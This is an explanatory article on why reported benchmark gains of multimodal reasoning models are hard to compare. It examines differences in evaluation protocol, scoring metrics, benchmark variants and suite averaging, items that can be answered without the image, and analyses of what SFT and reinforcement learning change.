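# Why reported gains of multimodal reasoning models are hard to compare: benchmarks, data overlap and evaluation variance

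## How a paper arrives at a reported gain

A multimodal reasoning model takes images and text as input and writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Typical tasks are geometry problems with a diagram, questions about charts, and exam questions that include a picture. Most of these models have three parts: a vision encoder extracts features from the image, a projector maps those features into the input space of a language model, and the language model produces the reasoning and the answer (Cho, Park and Park, 2026, *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*). The written reasoning is called a chain of thought. *Reinforced MLLM* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that it usually consists of text alone, even when the question depends on a picture.

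Since early 2025, research groups have steadily published new training methods for multimodal reasoning models. A typical paper contains a table in which the trained model scores a few points higher than the model it started from or a rival method. That difference is the reported gain. It is not necessarily the amount by which the training improved the model's reasoning, because several steps lie between a single test question and the number in the table, and each can change the number.

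### Two kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked answers to a set of questions. Developers adjust the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the worked answer. These examples can come from people, from a stronger model or from the model itself. In the last case, developers often use rejection sampling. They let the model answer many questions, keep the responses whose final answer matches the known one, and train on those.

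Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs the correct final answer but no worked solution. The model answers each training question several times, a program compares each final answer with the answer key, and the training makes the successful responses more likely. The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. In the version that Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, set out, each response i in a group gets a reward R_i of 1 or 0, and its weight in the update, the advantage, is

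A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer reached by luck after misreading the diagram gets the same advantage as one reached by sound reasoning.

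Either kind of training starts from a base model, a name that can be misleading. Many papers start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The Chinese company Alibaba released it in early 2025, and researchers were still using it as a starting point in late 2026. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its developers had already trained it with SFT on about two million examples, including step-by-step solutions from rejection sampling, and then on human preferences. Gains reported over this base model are therefore improvements on a model that had already been trained to reason about images.

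### From one question to a score

Geometry3K is a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. In an invented example typical of the collection, the diagram shows a triangle ABC with a right angle marked at C and sides AC, BC and AB labeled 6, 8 and x. The text is just "Find x." The answer key lists 10.

The evaluator first puts the question in a prompt, which might include instructions to reason step by step and to put the final answer in a box (a typesetting command that a program can find easily). The model receives the picture and the prompt and generates its output token by token. A setting called temperature controls how random each token choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. At temperature 1.0 it samples from its own probabilities, so a second run can produce different reasoning and a different answer.

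Suppose the output identifies the two labelled sides, applies the Pythagorean theorem and ends with 10 in a box. A program called an answer extractor finds the final answer, 10, in the output. A second program compares it with the answer key and gives the item a mark of 1. The mark could have been 0 if the same geometry had ended without a box, or if a token limit had cut the output off one line early. The benchmark score is the average mark over all items.

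Cho and colleagues ran such a chain on the 601 test items of Geometry3K at temperature 0. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 38.94% (234 correct items). After GRPO on Geometry3K's training set it scored 41.10% (247 items), and with their proposed method it scored 42.26% (254 items). The 2.2-point gain from GRPO is a net change of thirteen items, few enough that chance could plausibly explain it. Their own method gains 3.3 points over the base model but only 1.2 over GRPO, so the reported gain also depends on which model it is compared with.

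### One answer or several

At temperatures above zero, a model's answers can vary between runs, so evaluators can ask each question more than once and combine the answers into a score in different ways. Pass@1 is the accuracy of one sampled answer per question. Avg@k is the mean accuracy over k samples per question. Pass@k is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples.

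In a hypothetical benchmark of four items, a model answers each item four times. It gets the first item right four times, the second twice, the third once and the fourth never. Seven of the sixteen answers are correct, so avg@4 is 43.75%. Three of the four items have at least one correct answer, so pass@4 is 75%. Pass@1, measured with one sample per item, can be 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on which samples the evaluator draws. Avg@k estimates the same quantity as pass@1 with less noise, whereas pass@k is a different quantity and rises with k even for a model that guesses. On multiple-choice items with four options, guessing reaches a pass@8 of about 90%.

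Papers measure accuracy in different ways, so two papers' "accuracy" columns can report different measures. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) uses avg@8 at temperature 1.0. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of text-only models, uses the same measure for mathematics, which it calls mean@8, but uses pass@1 for its out-of-domain benchmarks.

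### The gain as a difference between two protocols

A protocol is everything an evaluator fixes: the items, the prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit, the method of extracting answers, the software and the hardware. A full description is long. *Vero* (2026), for example, specifies the evaluation toolkit (LMMs-Eval), two judge models with four sampling settings, separate decoding settings for different model families, and avg@5 with a standard error. It also includes extra rules for one model that followed instructions poorly.

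With protocols made explicit, the number in the table is

reported gain = score(trained model, protocol A) − score(comparator, protocol B)

Adding and subtracting the comparator's score under protocol A splits this into two parts:

reported gain = [score(trained model, A) − score(comparator, A)] + [score(comparator, A) − score(comparator, B)]

The first bracket compares two models under one protocol. The second compares the same model under protocols A and B, so it doesn't reflect any effect of training. It disappears only if the two protocols are the same. Even then, the first bracket measures the effect of the training on reasoning only if the test items are new to both models and the difference is larger than chance would produce.

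The models in a comparison are often evaluated under different protocols, and papers sometimes document this. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) takes the scores of some comparison models from the OpenCompass leaderboard and others from the original papers, and it produces the rest with greedy decoding. A single table can therefore mix several protocols. Reusing scores is understandable, since re-running a dozen models takes time and computing power, but in some comparisons an unknown part of the reported gain may come from the difference in protocol.

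### One model, many scores

Many groups have evaluated the same untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their published scores happen to measure the second bracket. Four benchmarks recur in these evaluations. MathVerse has 3,940 items with images, made from 788 mathematics problems in five versions each. MathVision has 3,040 competition problems. The commonly used part of MathVista has 1,000 questions about diagrams, charts and tables, and the commonly used part of We-Math has 1,740 problems.

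The table draws on four sources besides Alibaba's own figures and the two 2026 papers above. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, used a second language model to judge the boxed answers, and they warn that their scores may differ from those in other papers because of protocol differences. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) and *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) list the model as a comparison or starting point. A dash means the source's results table has no score for that benchmark.

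| Source | MathVerse | MathVision | MathVista | We-Math | Stated settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* | 49.2 | 25.1 | 68.2 | – | "mini" sets of MathVerse and MathVista, full MathVision |
| Li and colleagues | 49.2 | 31.9 | – | – | Gemini-2.5-Flash judges answers that are not multiple choice |
| *Qianfan-VL* | 44.21 | 25.95 | 67.20 | – | chain of thought switched on |
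| Wei and colleagues | 43.83 | 24.87 | 66.30 | 62.87 | 3,940 MathVerse items; boxed answers; Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as judge |
| *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* | 40.2 | – | 68.5 | 47.8 | temperature 0 |
| Cho and colleagues | 39.01 | 23.72 | 63.6 | 60.80 | 3,940 MathVerse items; temperature 0; top-p 0.95; at most 2,048 tokens |
| Zhang and Liao | 28.53 | 18.51 | – | 46.13 | about 3,940 MathVerse items; exact match; avg@8; temperature 1.0 |

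The scores of one unchanged model span almost 21 points on MathVerse and about 5 on MathVista. The gains these papers report are often smaller than the spread on MathVerse. For example, the model of Wei and colleagues scores 46.40 on MathVerse after GRPO on Geometry3K. That is a gain of 2.6 points over their own figure for the base model, but it would be a gain of 17.9 over Zhang and Liao's figure and a loss of 2.8 against Alibaba's.

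Two groups can report the same score for a model on one benchmark and different scores on another. Li and colleagues match Alibaba's MathVerse score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B exactly, but their MathVision score for the same model is almost 7 points higher, at 31.9 compared with 25.1. The ranking of models can also change. In Li and colleagues' table, the 3B version without further training scores 40.4 on MathVision, which is higher than the 7B version, whereas Alibaba reports 21.2 for the 3B version, which is lower than the 7B version.

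It is hard to tell from the table which settings cause the differences, because the rows differ in several settings at once. The results for one trained model, PAPO-G-7B, come closer to isolating a cause. It scores 68.43 on MathVerse in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, the paper that introduced it, and 44.82 in Zhang and Liao. Both papers use exact match, avg@8 and temperature 1.0, and their scores for this model agree to the second decimal on four other benchmarks. The most likely explanation for the gap is the choice of questions, since the first paper dropped those with free-form answers, while Zhang and Liao kept the full set of image questions. If so, that choice changed the model's MathVerse score by 23.6 points.

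On We-Math, *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) reports a score of 34.4 for the untrained model, about 28 points below the accuracy that Wei and colleagues report. The two papers may have used different metrics, since the benchmark also has a stricter official metric, which *We-Math 2.0* (2025) uses as its main one. If the lower score is based on the stricter metric, that would explain such a gap, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

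*PRPO* (2026) has the most lopsided comparison in this group. It reports that plain GRPO raises Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVerse score from 39.5 to 66.5, a gain of 27 points. Its GRPO row matches the one in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* to the first decimal in all eight columns, but the main results table in that paper has no row for the untrained model. The 39.5 and the 66.5 therefore probably come from separate evaluations. The 39.5 is also close to what Cho and colleagues measured on the full set of image items, while the 66.5 matches a score on the reduced set. This is not proof, but a good part of the gain may come from using different questions for the two scores.

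Using one protocol for both models removes this problem, but the size of the gain can still depend on the protocol. Zhang and Liao state that they used a single pipeline for all models, and they report that plain GRPO gains 13.9 points on MathVerse, from 28.53 to 42.42. Cho and colleagues report a gain of 2.1 points, from 39.01 to 41.12. Zhang and Liao also trained on more data, making two passes over about 39,000 problems, while Cho and colleagues made one pass over about 2,100. Yet the two trained models' scores differ by only 1.3 points. The gains differ by 11.8 points, and 10.5 of those points come from the difference in the model's reported scores before training.

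## Which benchmarks are used and what their scores measure

The name of a benchmark is often not enough to tell which items a paper used or how it scored them. Papers also run different sets of benchmarks, and the choice of set can change which method has the higher average.

### The usual tests

Eight tests recur in papers on multimodal reasoning models, often together with Geometry3K.

| Benchmark | Typical item | Items usually scored |
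|---|---|---|
| MathVista | a chart, table, geometry diagram or rendered scene, with a question that needs arithmetic or logic | 1,000 (the "testmini" split) |
| MathVerse | a school geometry or function problem with a diagram | 3,940 (788 problems in five versions) |
| MathVision | a competition problem with a picture, from 16 mathematical disciplines and five levels of difficulty | 3,040, or a small split of 304 |
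| We-Math | a school problem tied to one or more of 67 concepts | 1,740 (also called "testmini") |
| DynaMath | a problem written as a program, which redraws the figure and changes the numbers | 5,010 (501 problems in ten variants) |
| LogicVista | a multiple-choice puzzle of the kind found in aptitude tests | 448 |
| MMMU | a college exam question with a figure, from 30 subjects | 900 (the validation split) |
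| MMMU-Pro | a harder selection from MMMU, with up to ten answer options | 1,730 |

Small open models have improved quickly on these tests. Zhang and Liao's best models, trained from Alibaba's newer Qwen3-VL-8B, score 48.3% on MathVision and 81.1% on We-Math, compared with 18.5% and 46.1% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They also score 66.9% on DynaMath, 61.1% on LogicVista, 55.1% on MathVerse and 49.0% on MMMU-Pro. On MathVista, the larger VL-Rethinker-72B had already reached 80.4% in 2025, according to a table in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025).

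These scores come from open models with 8 or 72 billion parameters, so the best scores of late 2026 are at least this high. We-Math and MathVista are clearly the closest to their highest achievable scores, which are somewhere below 100% because some items are faulty. The starting score matters when comparing gains, because a five-point gain removes a quarter of a model's errors if it starts from 80% but only a sixteenth if it starts from 20%.

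### One name, several tests

Five versions of each MathVerse problem divide the same information differently between text and picture. Text Dominant describes in words even what the diagram clearly shows. Text Lite drops those descriptions, and Vision Intensive also drops properties that a reader can see, such as parallel lines. Vision Dominant moves essential values, such as angle sizes, from the text to the diagram. Vision Only puts the whole question inside the picture. A sixth version has no picture, and papers on multimodal models usually leave it out.

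Scores differ widely between versions. *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 55.2% on Text Dominant and 38.7% on Vision Dominant. Training with SFT and then GRPO raised the Vision Dominant score by 2.7 points but lowered the Vision Intensive score by 1.7, so whether training improved the score depends on the version.

Two of the overall scores in the same table do not match the scores for the five versions. Every version has 788 items, so the overall score should be the plain mean of the five, as it is for the untrained model (44.0). For the model trained with SFT and GRPO, the table gives 45.8, but the five scores average 44.6. For PSO, the method that the paper proposes, it gives 47.6, but the five scores average 48.8. PSO's lead over SFT and GRPO is therefore 1.8 points by the printed overall scores and 4.2 points by the recalculated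 means. The mismatch may come from an error or a different weighting.

We-Math has different scoring rules as well. It breaks composite problems into subproblems, one for each concept involved. Many papers report plain accuracy over all 1,740 items. The official metric instead gives one mark per composite problem, and it takes the subproblems into account:

- A model that solves the composite problem and all its subproblems gets 1.
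- A model that solves the subproblems but fails the composite problem gets 0.5.
- A model that solves the composite problem but fails a subproblem gets 0 under the strict rule, which treats the success as rote memorization. The loose rule still gives it 1 if it solved at least one subproblem.

If a model solves a two-step problem but only one of its two subproblems, its plain accuracy on these three items is 67%, its strict score is 0 and its loose score is 1.

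Three other benchmark names are similarly ambiguous. A MathVision score can come from the full set or from the small split, where one item changes the score by a third of a point. DynaMath has an average accuracy and a much stricter "worst-case" accuracy, which counts a problem only if the model solves all ten variants. MMMU-Pro has a standard format and a vision format, in which the question and answer options are part of the image. Cho and colleagues use only the vision format, while the benchmark's headline score is the average over both formats.

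### Suites and averages

Most papers report scores on a suite of tests and the average of those scores. The table compares the suites used in six papers. Besides the papers already named, it includes two that propose new RLVR methods, *Anchoring What Matters* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), and one that analyzes existing models, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026).

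| Paper | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | We-Math | DynaMath | LogicVista | MMMU family | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | MMMU | MME, MMStar, ChartQA, RealWorldQA, MMBench |
| Li, Li and Zhou | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Zhang and Liao | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | MMMU-Pro | Geometry3K |
| Song and colleagues, 7B models | yes | twice | – | yes | – | yes | – | Geometry3K, MMK12, object counting |
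| Cho and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | MMMU-Pro | Geometry3K, EMMA |
| Xiao and colleagues | yes | twice | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | Geometry3K, MMK12, ScienceQA, object counting, HallusionBench, VLMsAreBlind, V*Bench |

MathVerse is the only test in all six suites. In two of them it counts twice, because the average includes both the full benchmark and a vision-dependent subset of it.

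This double counting is enough to reverse the order of two methods. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and with DAPO, a popular variant of it, and scored both models on eight tests:

| Test | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 47.40 | 51.73 |
| MathVerse | 47.84 | 43.77 |
| MathVista | 66.46 | 65.56 |
| We-Math | 56.61 | 49.73 |
| MMK12 | 45.52 | 43.74 |
| LogicVista | 43.82 | 46.09 |
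| Object counting | 72.69 | 80.50 |
| MathVerse, vision-dependent subset | 43.56 | 37.41 |
| **Average of all eight** | **52.99** | **52.32** |
| **Average without the subset** | **54.33** | **54.45** |

GRPO leads by 0.7 points when the average includes the subset and trails by 0.1 when it doesn't. Leaving out object counting instead would put GRPO ahead by 1.9 points. All three averages are correct, but whether one method is better "on average" depends on which tasks are included, and that choice has little to do with either method.

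In Xiao and colleagues' fourteen-test suite, the ranking of two models also depends on how often MathVerse is counted. VL-Rethinker-7B and NoisyRollout are both published models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VL-Rethinker leads 60.58 to 60.22 over all fourteen tests, but NoisyRollout leads 60.97 to 60.09 if MathVerse counts only once. Even in a longer suite, counting one benchmark more than once can change which model leads when their overall scores are close and that benchmark separates them by 12 points or more.

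In other cases, a method's rank depends on which test is used. Cho and colleagues retrained PAPO, the method from *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, on Geometry3K. The 7B model gained 3.3 points over the base model on We-Math but lost 0.1 to 1.3 points on each of the other four mathematical tests. Plain GRPO lost 0.7 points on We-Math and gained 2.1 on MathVerse. PAPO would therefore rank well above GRPO if a paper reported only We-Math, but below the base model if it reported only MathVerse.

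The plain mean over tests also weights items very unequally. In Cho and colleagues' suite, one Geometry3K item affects the average as much as six or seven MathVerse items.

The same accuracy gain is a larger number when reported as a relative percentage than in percentage points. Song and colleagues report a relative gain of 10.57% over DAPO for their 7B model, which is a difference of 5.5 points in accuracy (57.85 against 52.32).

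### MathLens: separating perception from reasoning

A model can fail a geometry problem by misreading the diagram or by reasoning badly after reading it correctly. Accuracy is the same in both cases. Chung and colleagues built MathLens, a set of 926 geometry problems, to tell these failures apart.

They started from FormalGeo-7K, a collection that includes Geometry3K and describes each problem symbolically. The description consists of a list of facts, such as "angle ABC measures 50°", and a goal, such as "compute angle A". From each list they produced four matching parts:

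- a new diagram, which a program draws by solving for coordinates that satisfy the facts
- a text that states the same facts in words
- a question without any fact that the diagram supplies, so that nobody can answer it from the question alone
- about seven perception probes, each a two-option question about one fact, such as which of two angles measures 50°

Each problem has six altered versions of its diagram, made, for example, by rotating the figure, renaming its points or adding irrelevant lines. Two authors screened everything by hand and kept 56% of the candidate problems. Most of the rejected ones had invalid or hard-to-read diagrams.

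A model's results on these parts determine the type of each error. It is a perception error if the model solves the problem from the text but fails a probe, and a reasoning error if the model passes the probes but fails with the text. A model can also fail both. If it passes all the probes and solves the text version but gets the diagram version wrong, the error is "multimodal-specific". This last category covers whatever the others don't, so it can include a failure to combine what the model reads with what it infers, but also lower-level problems, such as locating the right object in the figure.

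The main study covers two base models and eleven models trained from them, all with seven to nine billion parameters. Most ran with greedy decoding. For the changes between stages of training, the paper gives paired bootstrap intervals. These are computed by repeatedly drawing 926 problems at random from the benchmark's 926, with repeats allowed, and calculating the difference between the two models' scores on each draw. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these differences. It is paired because both models are scored on the same problems in each draw. The interval accounts for chance in which problems are in the benchmark, but not for variation between training runs.

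#### Does MathLens rank models as other benchmarks do?

Chung and colleagues checked their benchmark, MathLens, by correlating its scores with those on established tests. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank models in the same order, was 0.83 with MathVista, 0.86 with MathVerse and 0.67 with MathVision. They conclude that MathLens measures the same skills as these tests.

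The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. They are based on eight models, compared with 13 in the main study, and the scores on the other benchmarks come from earlier work. Two of the eight models have 72 billion parameters and take the top two places on MathLens, MathVerse and MathVision. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's table for the six 7B models alone gives 0.77, 0.66 and 0.20. These values are rough because there are only six models, but most reported gains appear in comparisons between 7B models.

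In the same table, three of the trained 7B models (R1-Onevision, MM-Eureka and ThinkLite-VL) score higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVerse and MathVision but lower on MathLens. ThinkLite-VL is 6.1 points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista and 0.3 points behind it on MathLens.

#### What SFT and RL changed

The next table lists the accuracies of the models that start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. "Consistency" is the share of pairs of diagram variants on which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong.

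| Model and stage | Text instead of diagram | Original diagram | Redrawn diagram | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 38.9 | 34.7 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| VL-Rethinker, multimodal RL | 41.1 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 37.3 |
| R1-ShareVL, multimodal RL | 42.1 | 36.7 | 35.4 | 41.3 |
| R1-Onevision, multimodal SFT | 36.7 | 35.4 | 29.8 | 24.0 |
| R1-Onevision, then RL | 35.9 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 28.5 |
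| Vision-R1, multimodal SFT | 35.2 | 34.3 | 26.8 | 21.1 |
| Vision-R1, then RL | 48.6 | 44.5 | 36.0 | 39.4 |
| Revisual-R1, text-only SFT | 62.3 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 41.0 |
| Revisual-R1, then RL | 63.8 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| OVR, text-only SFT | 66.2 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 42.9 |
| OVR, then RL | 70.4 | 49.8 | 43.7 | 49.9 |

SFT on examples with images barely changed two models' accuracy on the original textbook diagrams, but it lowered their accuracy on redrawn ones by 3.4 and 6.4 points and made their answers less consistent. Chung and colleagues suspect overfitting to familiar diagrams. They write that fine-tuned models consistently surpass their base models, but these two do not, and neither does R1-Onevision after RL. Vision-R1's full training, which combines SFT and RL, added 9.8 points on original diagrams but only 2.8 on redrawn ones. A benchmark made of textbook figures would show only the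 larger gain.

SFT on text-only reasoning raised scores most on problems given as text, by 23 and 27 points. It also added about 6 points on redrawn diagrams and improved scores on the perception probes, although its training data contained no images. Chung and colleagues think that the models learned to reconsider a first misreading. In the reasoning of two models, they found more phrases such as "Wait," in answers that had become correct after training than in answers that were correct all along. That fits their explanation, but harder questions might produce both more hesitation and more room for improvement.

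In their account, RL mainly improves perception. Revisual-R1 fits this well, since its RL stage added 6.6 points on redrawn diagrams and 1.5 on text. OVR fits less well, with gains of 5.0 on diagrams and 4.2 on text, and Vision-R1's RL stage helped text more (13.4) than diagrams (9.2). The probes support the claim more strongly. RL improved most models on them, but unevenly. VL-Rethinker rose from 65.6% to 81.7% at recognizing points on a common circle but fell from 57.4% to 50.0%, the chance level with two options per probe, at recognizing equal lengths.

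RL also made answers more consistent in every family. It did little to reduce the multimodal-specific errors, which made up a larger share of the remaining failures as other errors became rarer.

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of SFT or RL, because the published models also differ in training data and settings. Their main problem set covers only geometry. On a supplementary set of 107 problems from other domains, changes in perception were similar but less stable, while text-only SFT substantially reduced pure reasoning errors.

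### The "Frankenstein-style" analysis

Li, Li and Zhou ask a similar question with different measurements. They studied three training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual-R1, each with SFT followed by RL, and used three scores:

- Vision is the share of general MathVista questions that a model answers correctly with the image and wrongly with a black image in its place.
- Vision-to-reasoning alignment is the share of mathematical MathVista questions that it answers correctly both with the image and with a black image plus a written description.
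- Reasoning is accuracy on MATH-500, a set of text-only mathematics problems.

The average over their four benchmarks rose from the base model to the SFT model and again to the RL model, but the separate scores for vision, alignment and reasoning did not follow this pattern. For the three recipes, in the order above, the RL stage changed the vision score by −5, +6 and −5 points, the alignment score by +6, +8 and +3, and the reasoning score by 0, +2 and +7. They conclude that RL reliably improves alignment and reasoning, but not vision.

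All these scores are whole percentages, which would fit samples of about 100 items. If the samples are that small, changes of a few points are weak evidence. The vision score falls when a model gets better at answering without the image, even if its accuracy with the image stays the same.

Li, Li and Zhou divided the 28 layers of the language model into early, middle and late thirds. They swapped image information between paired pictures at one layer at a time, and skipped single layers on text problems. From this they located visual processing mostly in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the late ones. After RL, the reasoning tokens paid more attention to image tokens in the middle and late layers. Li, Li and Zhou then copied layers from each RL model into its SFT counterpart. Copying the middle and late thirds raised alignment by 4, 5 and 3 points and reasoning by 3, 1 and 4,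 which they take as evidence that the useful changes are in those layers.

The merging results are less specific than this conclusion, because copying the early and middle thirds instead worked about as well, raising alignment by 8, 4 and 2 points and reasoning by 0, 4 and 3. In MMR1, copying only the early third raised reasoning by 19 points, to well above the full RL model's score.

In the last experiment, they repeated the RL training with one third frozen. They write that freezing the late third eliminates the improvements, but in their table that run keeps six of the eight points RL added to alignment and all eight it added to reasoning. The table also lists a reasoning score of 26 for the OpenMMReasoner SFT model, which scores 78 in the merging table. The most likely reason is that the two experiments used different evaluation settings, which would make their results hard to combine.

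Chung et al. and Li et al. agree that a rising benchmark average can accompany very different changes in a model's abilities. They seem to contradict each other on what RL improves. Chung et al. find better perception but little progress in combining it with reasoning, while Li et al. find better alignment but no reliable progress in vision.

The definitions probably explain much of this conflict. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 problems before RL, including 10 for which it passes the separate perception and reasoning tests. After RL it fails 50, including 15 of this kind. Multimodal-specific errors have risen from 10 to 15, but the alignment score can also rise because the model now solves more problems from both image and text.

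Revisual-R1, which both groups tested, shows the same problem for perception. Between its SFT and RL stages, accuracy rose on nine of the ten types of MathLens probe, which test whether a model can read particular facts from a geometry diagram, and stayed level on the tenth. Li, Li and Zhou's vision score fell from 40 to 35 between the same stages. That score counts general questions that the model can answer only with the image, so part of the fall may be due to better guessing without the image.

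## Benchmark questions that need no image or have wrong answers

A model can gain marks on a visual benchmark without getting better at using images, either by guessing the right option or by working out the answer from the question text alone. It can also lose marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. These faults change the size of a reported gain even when the models being compared run under the same protocol.

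### Guessing among options

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of four-option items and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/4

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, improving from knowing 40% of the answers to knowing 50% raises its score on four-option questions from 55% to 62.5%, a gain of 7.5 points instead of 10. The measured gain would be 5 points on yes/no questions and 9 points on questions with ten options.

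Random guessing is only an assumption, and guessing can also inflate a gain. If the model that can answer 40% of the items without guessing learns to rule out two of the three wrong options on the rest, its score rises from 55% to 70%, although it still couldn't answer any more items without the options.

In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, ran 27 models with up to about ten billion parameters on 33 datasets to build a cleaned collection called DatBench. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, the models averaged 77.56% with answer options and 40.53% without them. By the formula above, removing lucky guesses alone would lower the average to about 70%, so the remaining drop of about 30 points must have another source. Options probably give clues to the answer, and the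 model that judged the free-form answers may have rejected some correct ones.

In LogicVista the options are often pictures, so a model cannot write the answer out. For items that need their options, the DatBench team proposes circular evaluation, which repeats each item with the options in rotated positions and counts it as correct only if the model is right every time. With four options, four independent random guesses would pass 0.4% of items. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) instead dropped the multiple-choice items from MathVista and MathVision before measuring what RLVR changed.

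### Questions that models answer blind

A blind-solvable item is one that models answer correctly with the image removed. Some items need only general knowledge, such as the number of stages in a mosquito's development. Some ask about things for which the typical answer is usually right, such as the color of a toilet. Others state the whole problem in the text. One MathVision item asks how many times Mary writes the digit 2 when she writes the numbers from 1 to 30, and the answer is 13 regardless of the picture. A model may also answer without the image because it remembers the item from its training data.

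To find questions that can be answered without the image, Joshi and colleagues gave all 27 models only the question text. For most free-form datasets, they discarded an item if even one model got it right. For MathVerse, LogicVista, MMMU-Pro and the multiple-choice items of MathVista and MathVision, they discarded it if more than six models did. This removed 48% of the items in the four mathematics and logic tests combined and 72% of those in a "general" group, which consists almost entirely of VQA-v2, an older set of everyday questions about photographs.

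Both figures probably overstate how many items are blind-solvable. If 27 models guess independently among four options, an average of 6.75 answer each item correctly, and more than six do so on 53% of items. The filter would then discard about half of a four-option test even if no model did better than chance. Real models don't guess independently, so the true error rate is unknown. In VQA-v2, one correct guess of "yes" among 27 models is enough to remove a question. A strict filter is reasonable for building a clean test, but the share it removes is a poor measure of how many items are faulty.

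Repeated attempts help to separate lucky guesses from questions a model can really solve without the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts without the images, but only 4 on all three. The share of questions that appear solvable without images also depends on which models are tested. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that 46.1% of 4,751 questions were answered without the image by at least one of five models, and that leaving out any one model lowers this share to between 38.3% and 45.6%.

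Another approach is to subtract chance from the accuracies. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, calculate the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps without images:

share kept = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

They applied this to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, the model scores 46.5% with images and 39.4% without, and chance is 26.0%. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the figures are 49.3%, 40.9% and 37.7%. The ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them is similar on both, at 0.85 for MathVerse and 0.83 for BLINK, but after correcting for chance it is 0.66 for MathVerse and 0.27 for BLINK. MathVerse therefore depends much less on its images than BLINK does, at least for this model and in this format.

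Larger models also do well without images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that four leading models of late 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were removed, though these ratios include answers that were correct by chance. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions without images (48%), compared with 76% with them, even though the benchmark's developers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. Its accuracy without images fell on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a test with that wording finds fewer questions that can be solved without images.

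### How text training raises visual scores

Suppose that 30% of a benchmark's questions can be answered without the image, and that training raises accuracy on them by 10 points by improving text reasoning. The benchmark score then rises by 3 points, with no change in how the model uses images.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *X-Reasoner* that can be used to estimate this effect. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on text alone, with SFT followed by RLVR, and its scores rose on four visual benchmarks. They then removed the items that the models consistently solved in three attempts without the image, and compared the base and trained models on the rest. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

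| Benchmark | Items | Removed as text-solvable | Gain on all items | Gain on remaining items | Share of net gain from removed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 900 | 308 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 259 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 41% |
| MathVista | 1,000 | 257 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 68% |
| MathVision | 3,040 | 448 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 41% |

On MathVista, for example, the trained model answers 62 more items correctly than the base model, but only 20 more on the 743 items left after filtering. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trained model has real multimodal reasoning ability, and its gains of 2 to 3 points on the remaining items support this. But on MathVista and MMMU, more than half of the net gain came from items that didn't need the picture. These shares may be somewhat too high, because the filter tends to remove items that favor the model that reasons better over text.

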